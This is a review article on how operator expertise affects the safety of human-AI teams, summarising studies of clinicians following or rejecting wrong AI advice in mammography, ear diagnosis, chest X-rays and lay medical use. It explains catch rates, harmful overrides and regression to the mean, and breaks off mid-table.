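# Operator expertise and the safety of human-AI teams

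## What is operator expertise, and how can a human-AI team fail?

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system working on the same task. Usually the AI proposes an answer and the person decides what to do with it. The operator is the person who uses, directs or checks the system when a decision is made. Radiologists work this way with software that rates scans, programmers with agents that write code, and analysts with models that summarise documents. AI systems make mistakes, so the team's safety depends partly on whether the operator notices them. Psychologists studied the same problem in aircraft cockpits before it arose in hospitals and offices. Operator expertise is the knowledge and skill that the person brings. It comes in several kinds, and an operator may have one without another.

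Radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale called BI-RADS, on which 2 means a benign finding and 4 means a suspicious one that calls for a biopsy. AI software might suggest a 4 for a mammogram that shows a harmless cyst. A first-year resident sees nothing alarming but assumes the software has detected something subtle and enters a 4, so the patient has a biopsy she did not need. A specialist in breast imaging, given the same image and suggestion, recognises the cyst and enters a 2.

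The specialist in this story did better than most would. Dratsch and colleagues put radiologists in roughly this position. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers in their study rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced readers.

### Kinds of expertise

The resident and the specialist differ most obviously in domain expertise, which is knowledge and skill in the task itself, apart from any AI tool. Tool experience is practice with a particular system, including knowledge of where it fails. General AI literacy is an understanding of how such systems work and what kinds of mistakes they make. Seniority is rank and years in the profession. People often use it as a proxy for domain expertise because it is easy to look up, but someone can work in a field for years with little practice at the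 task in question.

Suppose a head of radiology has thirty years of service and is known for her work in chest imaging. She reads mammograms twice a month and first used the department's mammogram software on Monday. A trainee has read mammograms with that software every day for a year and has learned that it tends to flag old surgical scars as tumours. The head outranks the trainee and knows far more radiology, but when the software flags a scar, the trainee is probably the safer operator. The hospital's data scientist has more AI literacy than either of them and could explain how a neural network learns, but cannot read a mammogram.

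Researchers do not always distinguish between kinds of expertise, and "expert" can mean quite different people from one study to the next. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) use the word for people who rate their own financial expertise highly, and warn that it does not imply credentials. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment on estimating used-car prices, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured knowledge of cars and familiarity with AI separately, but excluded professional dealers and appraisers.

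That exclusion is typical of the field. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people followed AI advice when they should. Twenty of them used lay participants or crowd workers, so much of what researchers know about measuring reliance comes from studies of people with little domain expertise.

### Four outcomes of advice

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) sorts decisions into four outcomes, according to whether the advice was right and whether the operator followed it. Mishra and colleagues applied the same division to their used-car experiment, in which 240 participants judged whether an asking price was reasonable or too high, with advice from a model. The researchers chose the listings so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them. The percentages below are shares of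 all decisions by the participants who saw only the model's verdict.

| | AI's answer is right | AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator follows it | Right result (50.8%) | Overreliance: wrong result (14.1%) |
| Operator rejects it | Under-reliance: wrong result (24.2%) | Error caught: right result (10.9%) |

The catch rate is the share of the AI's errors on which the operator still reaches the right result. In the table, the AI was wrong on 25 of every 100 decisions and participants got 10.9 of those right, so their catch rate was about 44%. The harmful override rate is the share of the AI's correct answers on which the operator ends with a wrong result. The AI was right on the other 75 decisions and participants got 24.2 of those wrong, so their harmful override rate was about 32%.

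These participants were right on about 62% of decisions, while the AI alone would have been right on 75%. They caught a fair share of the AI's errors, but they also overruled it on many of the far more numerous cases in which it was right. A team's total error depends on how often the operator does each of these and on the AI error rate, the share of cases the AI gets wrong.

The used-car task had only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected wrong advice was right. In most real work, a person can reject wrong advice and still get the wrong result. A radiologist can replace a wrong rating with another wrong rating, and a programmer can spot a bug and fix it badly. The catch rate therefore counts right results, not rejections.

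Quoting one rate without the other also makes little sense. An operator who accepts everything has a catch rate and a harmful override rate of 0%, while one who rejects everything, in a task with two possible answers, scores 100% on both. Neither can tell good advice from bad, and a person can move from the first extreme towards the second just by becoming more suspicious. A skilled operator has a high catch rate and a low harmful override rate.

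In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, extra information made participants more inclined to agree with the model, whether or not it was right, without making them more skilled at judging its verdicts. Besides the overall verdict, some participants saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. They had a lower harmful override rate than the other participants (about 25% against 30%), but also a lower catch rate (35.8% against 41.9%).

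Neither rate shows why an operator went wrong. A doctor who enters the same wrong diagnosis as the AI may have followed its advice, or may have made the mistake unaided. Most experimenters therefore ask for an answer first, then show the advice and allow a revision. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they examined. Recording the first answer gives eight combinations of right and wrong answers instead of four. A common scoring method, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, excludes every case in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because those cases give no evidence that the person weighed the advice.

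Researchers can also look for the cause of an error by including a comparison group that never sees the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 trial, physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave that diagnosis in 56.9% of consultations, and physicians who did not see it made the same error in 40.4%. The gap could be chance (p = .09). Even if it is real, the results suggest that many errors that look like overreliance would have happened without the advice. The cause makes no difference to the patient, and a safety assessment can begin with the catch rate alone. But raising the catch rate requires knowing the cause, because a doctor who cannot make the correct diagnosis needs different help from one who made it and then abandoned it.

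### Errors of commission and omission

The used-car participants received advice every time, but many AI tools issue an alert only when they detect something. For these tools, a missing alert can be as much of an error as a false one. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, separates two kinds of human error. An error of commission happens when people follow an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite contradictory information. An error of omission happens when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid didn't detect it.

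Software that checks prescriptions can lead a doctor to make an error of commission, such as withdrawing a drug the patient needs because of a false warning, or an error of omission, such as approving a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared. Participants in the experiment *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software gave no alert than when they had no software.

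Skitka's experiment used a simplified flight simulator and 80 undergraduates. They tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told this half that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid made a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these recommendations.

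The students who had the aid underestimated its accuracy. It was right about 94% of the time, but when asked afterwards they put the figure at around 82%, so a high opinion of the aid does not explain their errors. They also got more of the 100 events right overall than the students who worked alone (88.7 against 83.7), so the aid was worth having even though it introduced new errors.

Psychologists call the underlying tendency automation bias. People favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or let it replace their own checking. Skitka's students show why it helps to distinguish automation bias from trust. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. An operator short of time may follow a system she doubts, so a questionnaire about trust will miss some of the people who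 follow wrong advice.

### Use, misuse and disuse

Much of the vocabulary in this field goes back to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 article *Humans and Automation*, which defines four terms. "Use" is an operator's voluntary switching of automation on or off. "Misuse" is overreliance on automation, which leads to failures of monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" is the neglect or underuse of automation that would have helped. "Abuse" is the automation of a function by designers and managers without due regard for its effects on the people who must work with it.

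Lee and See illustrate misuse with accidents. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over as it crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course and run aground. Both crews were professionals, so domain expertise had not protected them. Lee and See's example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of using them.

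Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose 5 scans in 1,000 show a cancer, and a detector flags all 5 along with 5% of the healthy scans. It will raise about 55 alarms, of which about 50 are false. An operator who has learned from this to dismiss alarms has tool experience of a kind, but that habit will harm a patient when the alarm is real.

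"Misuse" has since acquired a second meaning. In discussions of AI safety, it usually means using a system to do harm on purpose, for instance by asking it for help with a weapon. Parasuraman and Riley's misuse is inadvertent. The two need separate names, overreliance for the inadvertent kind and deliberate misuse for the other, because expertise may well affect them in opposite ways. The knowledge that helps a well-meaning chemist notice a model's mistake would also help a malicious chemist correct it.

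### Safety cases and two expectations about experts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use and setting. When a person checks the AI's work, part of the argument is that this person will notice enough of its mistakes. In radiology, that may be true of a specialist but not of a resident.

People who write about AI advice tend to expect novices to trust the AI too much and follow it when it is wrong, and experts to trust it too little and reject good advice. Wolczynski and colleagues present both as established patterns and attribute them mainly to self-confidence, since people who feel capable are less willing to defer. There is some support for each. *Do as AI say* (Gaube and colleagues, 2021) found that physicians with less expertise in the task agreed more with the advice they received, though physicians at every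 level often failed to dismiss bad advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study, found something stranger than simple distrust among experts, who were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI had agreed with it.

Novices are expected to have a low catch rate, and experts a high harmful override rate. Both could be true merely because experts are harder to persuade, in which case replacing a novice with an expert would trade one kind of error for another. Domain expertise should also help people tell when the AI is wrong. For example, a specialist who can recognise a cyst should reject the software's 4 when the finding is a cyst and accept it when the finding is a tumour. A study that reports only how often people agreed with the AI cannot show whether specialists make this distinction.

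## Do experienced clinicians catch more AI errors than beginners?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested whether experienced radiologists are better than beginners at telling good AI advice from bad. Later researchers have compared their results with this study's.

### The mammography experiment

Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. The researchers made up a suggested category for each image, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to give the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

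| Readers | AI's category was right | AI's category was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 readers) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11 readers) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5 readers) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The catch rate, shown in the last column, was more than twice as high for the very experienced readers as for the inexperienced ones. When the AI's category was right, the very experienced readers entered a wrong rating on 17.7% of mammograms, compared with 20.3% for the inexperienced readers, so their harmful override rate was slightly lower too. They could therefore tell good suggestions from bad to some extent, rather than simply distrusting the AI in general.

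Radiologists with over 15 years' experience on average still got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was misleading. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch said the research team had expected wrong suggestions to influence less experienced readers, but was surprised that they also affected the highly experienced ones.

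The moderately experienced readers' catch rate was only five points above the beginners', but they were swayed less when the AI's category was too high. The researchers scored how strongly these suggestions pulled ratings upwards, and the averages were 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. So the middle group's ratings were closer to the truth than the beginners', even though few of them were right.

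With only five readers in the top group, one unusually careful radiologist could have raised its average substantially. The readings also had no consequences for any patient. The AI was wrong on 30% of the last 40 mammograms, far more often than the systems hospitals use, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. It is hard to say which way this biased the results. Readers who see many errors may grow suspicious and catch more of them than they would in practice. But the errors were also invented, and may have been more or less convincing than a real system's mistakes.

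Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how each group would have rated those 12 images without one. The inexperienced readers might have got many of them wrong anyway.

### Ear infections with and without the AI

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, did collect answers given without AI. They showed photographs of 21 eardrums to 259 medical students and primary care doctors in Sweden and asked whether each ear was normal, had an acute infection, or had fluid behind the eardrum without an acute infection. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, this time with diagnostic probabilities from an AI that was again fictitious. The AI favoured the wrong diagnosis for three of the 21 photographs, and these are the results for those three.

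| Clinical experience | Correct without the AI | Correct with the AI's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

The most experienced doctors caught about twice as many of the AI's errors as the students did. But their accuracy was already 21 percentage points higher than the students' without the AI, and it was 19 points higher with the wrong suggestions. Those suggestions lowered the most experienced doctors' accuracy by 20 points, slightly more than any other group's. Proportionally, though, they lost less than the students did, about a third of their right answers compared with about half.

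The most experienced doctors in Hedman and colleagues' study appear to have given up nearly half of their correct first diagnoses when the AI contradicted them, although the researchers write that incorrect suggestions did not mislead this group. They base that claim on an index of automation bias, which was 0.9 for these doctors and 1.4 for students, and they interpret values above 1 as meaning that the AI misled people. The index appears to be the number of correct first diagnoses that people abandoned after a wrong suggestion, divided by the number they kept. Across all participants those counts were 174 and 148, which gives the reported overall value of 1.2. If so, a score of 0.9 would mean that the most experienced doctors abandoned about nine correct diagnoses for every ten they kept.

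Participants gave 585 wrong final diagnoses on the three misleading photographs, and in 411 of these cases they had been wrong before they saw the AI's suggestion. Much of the benefit of experience here came from ordinary knowledge of eardrums.

The experienced doctors also made better use of good advice than the students did. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, the doctors switched to the right answer more often than they kept their own, while students kept theirs slightly more often than they switched. This contradicts the common expectation that experts reject good advice.

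Three photographs are weak evidence, and they were harder to diagnose than the others even without the AI. The researchers acknowledge that years of practice measure seniority more directly than skill at diagnosing ear conditions. Participants abandoned about 9% of their correct diagnoses even when the AI had agreed with them, so some of the changed diagnoses on the misleading photographs probably had nothing to do with the AI.

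### Residents before and after specialist training

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, came closer to comparing people by domain expertise. They recruited ten radiology residents in the first three years of training and ten in the last two. The advanced residents had all completed a breast imaging rotation.

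The residents read 15 written cases, which ChatGPT had generated and two radiologists had checked. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was sound in one version and misleading in the other, and no resident saw both versions. The residents gave each case a BI-RADS score and chose the next step, such as a biopsy or a return to annual screening.

Early-stage residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was misleading. Advanced residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively. The gap was widest for the most dangerous error, when the AI understated the risk of a malignant case. Early-stage residents then managed 48% of cases correctly, down from 92%, while advanced residents managed 96% correctly. Each of these percentages for malignant cases comes from only about 25 decisions.

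The residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents gave the sound estimates a median of 5 and the misleading ones a median of 1. Early-stage residents gave them medians of 4 and 3, so they noticed a difference, but not a large enough one to act on.

The advanced residents in this study had at most about five years of training, yet they caught 89% of the AI's errors. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, radiologists with more than 15 years' experience caught 45.5%. The residents are unlikely to be the better radiologists, so the tasks probably account for the difference. The radiologists had to interpret images, and an ambiguous shadow can look more suspicious once a computer has flagged it. The residents read findings that someone had already described in words. The misleading estimates were also at least 33 percentage points away from the sound ones,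 so a resident who has learned that a mass with spiky edges is a warning sign will probably notice if the AI puts the risk at 15%.

The beginners again struggled partly because they lacked knowledge. Even when the AI's estimate was sound, early-stage residents gave a correct BI-RADS score to only 44% of malignant cases. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did not test anyone without an AI estimate, so they could not measure how much of the remaining gap came from overreliance.

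### Do experienced clinicians reject good advice?

In the mammogram, eardrum and resident studies, the most experienced group had both a higher catch rate and a lower harmful override rate than the least experienced. One small study found a trade-off instead. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians read children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. In two of each clinician's four cases, software underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a diagnosis.

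When the software was wrong, clinicians who had completed their medical training made the right decision 66.67% of the time, and trainees never did. When it was right, the trained clinicians were correct 56.25% of the time and the trainees 68.75%. Leroy and colleagues interpret this as useful scepticism that sometimes becomes excessive.

The samples are too small to support firm conclusions. The trainees' 0% is based on four decisions, and the trained clinicians' 66.67% on six. On the cases where the software was right, two more correct decisions out of 16 would have brought the trained clinicians level with the trainees. In one of the two cases that the software got wrong, the researchers also mistakenly left a sentence in the notes stating that the child had autism, so the participants could have read the answer.

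In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists also seemed unwilling to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. The researchers put the frequency of automation bias at only about 7%, so the main danger among these pathologists may have been under-reliance. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, although it seemed to make the resulting errors more severe.

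Even specialists can do worse by rejecting good advice, because they miss things too. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, surveyed 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments. About half were general practitioners, and the rest were residents and specialists in emergency medicine. The doctors looked at 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall that can kill if missed. They saw each X-ray first without the AI's markings and then with them, and said whether they would order a CT scan.

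On the subtle cases, doctors identified the pneumothorax unaided 54.8% of the time. Counting the CT scans they ordered after the AI's alert raised the figure to 85.0%. Specialists changed their decisions, as did general practitioners and residents. But in 128 of the 339 instances where doctors had seen no pneumothorax on a subtle case, they still declined a scan after the alert.

The AI was right about every X-ray in this study, so the results give no information about catching errors. A doctor who followed it blindly would have looked like an excellent operator. The exact figures are also uncertain, because about 30% of the doctors' pairs of answers were hard to reconcile. For example, a doctor might first report a pneumothorax and then say that the AI had persuaded them to drop the scan. The study still shows that experienced clinicians would lose a benefit if they learned to ignore an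 accurate system.

### Cancers that the AI misses

An AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer, which invites an error of omission.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of error in ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 cases without AI, then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed. On those cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

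Readers' eyes also paused slightly less often on these cases with the AI (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without it), a small change given how much sensitivity fell. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it, though eye tracking alone cannot confirm this.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect from the one Dratsch's team found. On 14 healthy cases that the system had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and only 21% without it. An example in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, may help explain why. The system marked three places on a normal mammogram but gave them suspicion scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious without the AI, and only two did with it.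 The low scores may have reassured them, even though the researchers classed the marks as false alarms.

The study shows that years of screening were not enough to protect readers from an error of omission. All ten readers were experienced, so it cannot show whether beginners would have missed even more. Missed cancers were also far more common in the test set than they would be in a clinic. Under more favourable conditions, the way AI directs attention can help. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists who used AI detected breast cancer more accurately, and that they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Spending less time on the rest of the breast is risky when the cancer is there.

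### Wrong advice from language models

A system that marks mammograms gives a location and a score. A language model can also give an argument for its answer, so a doctor has more to check and more that might persuade them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

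Doctors offered the altered recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the unaltered ones scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with the altered recommendations and 90.5% with the unaltered ones. Consulting the model was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted it. The errors therefore lowered the group's average even though many of the doctors in it may never have read them.

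Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. It also did not compare junior doctors with senior ones. It does show that doctors were still vulnerable to AI errors after 20 hours of AI literacy training. One possible reason is that doctors also tend to follow wrong advice from their colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. A course on the weaknesses of language models may do little to change that habit.

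Whether clinicians catch an AI error can depend heavily on how the advice is presented. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model. They resisted the model's wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when a citation appeared to support it. Citations also made them much more likely to accept correct advice.

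### Operators with no medical training

Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to people with no clinical experience in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which describes experiments on skin diagnosis with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia University article about the published version, reports that explanations from a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. It also reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, and that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

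Xu's explanation is that an expert can test the AI's reasoning against existing knowledge, while a beginner may treat that reasoning as part of the evidence. The resident study fits this explanation too, since the advanced residents knew what the described findings meant. But the physicians also deferred to the AI, and did so more when they saw its answer before forming their own judgement. Answering first does not guarantee protection either, because the Swedish doctors had diagnosed every eardrum unaided and still abandoned many correct diagnoses.

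Lay people did worse still when they had to manage the conversation themselves. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 UK adults. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action on a five-point scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

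When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these participants and named relevant conditions more often.

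Participants left out much of the information before they had any advice to judge. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and 16 began with a message that lacked important details. The participant supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor taking a history knows which details matter and asks for them, but many of these participants did not know what to mention.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but participants often left it out of their final answers. About 34% of the conditions that the models suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those that participants listed, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model advised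 one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Some participants steered the conversation away from a mistake.

Bean and colleagues did not test doctors on these scenarios, so we cannot tell from the trial how much medical training would have helped. Training does not always close the gap between a model alone and a person using it. In another trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on a set of diagnostic cases, while physicians with access to it scored 76%. The three models the public used in Bean and colleagues' trial are also old now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

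### How far experience reduces the problem

In each of the mammogram, eardrum and resident studies, the most experienced group caught about twice the share of AI errors that the least experienced group did, even though the studies used different tasks and definitions of experience. The most experienced groups also made fewer harmful overrides, so they were better at judging the advice and not merely harder to persuade. Some groups had so few participants that the similarity between the ratios may be partly luck. The finding that more experienced clinicians catch more errors is more secure, and the comparison of physicians with medical students and lay people supports it.

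The share of errors that experienced clinicians missed varied much more. It was about one in ten for the advanced residents, just over half for the very experienced radiologists and nearly two-thirds for the doctors with 11 or more years of practice. Wrong advice had no clear effect on the advanced residents, or on the physicians who diagnosed skin conditions before seeing the AI's answer. It still affected the experienced radiologists, Swedish doctors and NHS screening readers. A hospital that replaced beginners with specialists might catch twice as many of its AI's errors, but it would have to test those specialists on its own cases to learn whether they would catch nine in ten errors or one in three.

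## Why does experience sometimes fail to predict who is safe with AI?

In the mammography experiment, very experienced readers caught more than twice as many AI errors as beginners. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied five times as many radiologists and found that experience did not reliably predict who benefited from AI. These results need not conflict, because Dratsch's team counted right answers when the AI was wrong, while Yu's team measured how much AI improved each radiologist's judgements on average, whether the AI was right or wrong.

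### A study of 140 radiologists

The radiologists in Yu's study read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patient cases. For each X-ray, they gave the probability, from 0 to 100, that each of 15 findings, such as an enlarged heart or a rib fracture, was present. For some cases they also saw the probabilities that an AI model had produced. The researchers compared every answer with the average judgement of five chest specialists. If a radiologist said 30 and the specialists averaged 10, the error was 20 points. The researchers calculated the benefit of AI as a radiologist's average error without it minus their average error with it.

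Across all 15 findings, AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from a 1.4-point reduction in average error to a 1.3-point increase. Their average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these effects were large enough to change how some ranked against their colleagues.

In a survey, 136 of the radiologists reported their years of experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools. None of these answers reliably predicted who benefited. Yu and colleagues also combined all three in a statistical model. They fitted it to half of the radiologists, used it to predict who in the other half would benefit more, and then swapped the halves. Radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and those predicted to benefit less improved by 0.09. The question about AI tools covered any such tool, so it did not measure experience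 with the one used in the study.

The researchers then tried a direct measure of domain expertise, each radiologist's error without AI. Its association with benefit from AI was largely spurious. A simple analysis had seemed to show that AI helped weak readers most, as might be expected because they have more room to improve.

### Regression to the mean

Suppose Anna and Ben are equally skilled radiologists who each have an average error of 10 points over the long run, with or without AI. They each read two batches of X-rays without AI and one batch with it. On the first batch, Anna is unlucky and Ben is lucky.

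| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Error without AI, first batch | 13 | 7 |
| Error without AI, second batch | 10 | 10 |
| Error with AI | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent benefit, using the first batch | 3 | −3 |
| Apparent benefit, using the second batch | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who has only the first batch will wrongly conclude that Anna is the weaker radiologist, that AI helped her, and that it harmed Ben, the stronger one. The researcher has counted Anna's bad luck twice, first as low skill and then as improvement. The apparent improvement is regression to the mean. An extreme score is usually partly luck, and the same luck is unlikely to recur, so the next score is likely to be closer to the average.

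The solution is split sampling, in which the researcher uses one batch of cases to judge how skilled Anna and Ben are and a separate batch to calculate how much AI helped them. Real radiologists would also have good or bad luck in the second batch. But across many people, luck in one batch is unrelated to luck in the other, so it does not create a false association between skill and benefit.

Yu and colleagues also show the problem algebraically. Let u be a radiologist's true long-run error without AI, a the true error with AI, and e the luck in the measured error without AI. A researcher who uses the same cases for both purposes will estimate this slope between measured error and benefit:

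slope = [Cov(u − a, u) + Var(e)] / [Var(u) + Var(e)]

If AI helps everyone equally, the covariance and the true slope are both zero. The estimated slope is then Var(e) / [Var(u) + Var(e)], which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from luck. If luck accounts for a third of the variation, the researcher will find a slope of 0.33 even though there is no relationship.

In the real data, the simple analysis gave a highly statistically significant slope of 0.357, so each extra point of error without AI appeared to add about a third of a point to the benefit from AI. When Yu and colleagues used separate cases, the slope was still positive but no longer significant. The simple analysis had also suggested that AI increased the error of the most accurate readers by 1.1 points. With separate cases, the increase was 0.25 points, which could easily be chance.

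Skill and benefit could still be modestly related. For three of the 15 findings, weaker readers seemed to benefit more, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Regression to the mean cannot explain the mammography result either. Dratsch's team grouped readers by experience, not by their scores, so chance variation in the scores could not affect which group a reader was in.

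### Possible explanations for the conflict

The best-supported explanation is that skill predicts who will be accurate with AI, even if it doesn't predict who will benefit from it. A patient is better off with the more accurate doctor, even if AI helped another doctor more. When Yu and colleagues sorted radiologists into five groups by their error without AI, the average error with AI ranged from 8.0 points in the best group to 14.9 in the worst. Similarly, in the Swedish eardrum study, the most experienced doctors were the most accurate both before and after they saw wrong suggestions.

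An average can also hide opposite effects. The AI reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average when its probability was within 20 points of the specialists', but increased their error by 16.8 points when it was more than 80 points off. Experienced radiologists may have been much better at rejecting these wildly wrong predictions, though this is conjecture. Even if they were, their average benefit would barely have changed, because only 371 judgements involved such predictions, compared with 176,130 where the AI was within 20 points.

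Yu's data came from a larger project, which Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) describe in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The project eventually included 227 radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but access to its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, and reduced it when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

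Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of their own evidence. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and suspects pneumonia, and the AI reports a raised probability of pneumonia because of the same shadow. If she counts this as a second piece of evidence, she will become too confident. In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight reduces its benefit but never makes it harmful, whereas counting the same evidence twice can make it harmful. Reading X-rays for many years may do little to correct either habit, which could be one reason experience did not predict benefit.

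Years of practice are also a poor measure of skill at a particular task. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Yu's team measured skill on the task itself, and that skill did not reliably predict benefit either.

The range of expertise may matter more. Everyone in Yu's study was a professional radiologist, while several studies that found an advantage for experience included students or lay people. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* compared physicians across specialties. Those who were not experts in the task benefited considerably from correct AI advice with the relevant area marked on the image, and the effects differed in size from those for experts. Expertise might therefore predict benefit across professions but not within one. The mammography experiment fits this explanation poorly because all its readers were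 radiologists, though only five were in the most experienced group.

Finally, the two studies used different tools. Dratsch's team invented the AI's errors and made them unusually frequent. Yu's participants saw a real model's probabilities, after learning about its accuracy and trying it on practice cases. A real model may tend to fail on X-rays that are also hard for people, whereas an invented error can appear on an image that any specialist would read correctly. The participants may also have trusted the two systems to different degrees. These differences could explain a lot, but neither team varied them, so their effect on the results is unknown.

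### Do experienced doctors dismiss correct advice?

Experts might also fail to benefit from AI because they ignore it when it is right. Researchers often cite *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2020) as evidence of this. The team asked 68 novices and 12 experienced radiologists to decide from CT scans and lung measurements whether patients had COPD, a chronic lung disease. Each participant diagnosed one patient without AI advice, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice. The team made up the advice but told participants it was 90% accurate. The table shows the share of correct diagnoses in the main groups.

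| | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 81% | 87% | 46% |
| Doctors with up to a year of clinical experience | 71% | 95% | 65% |
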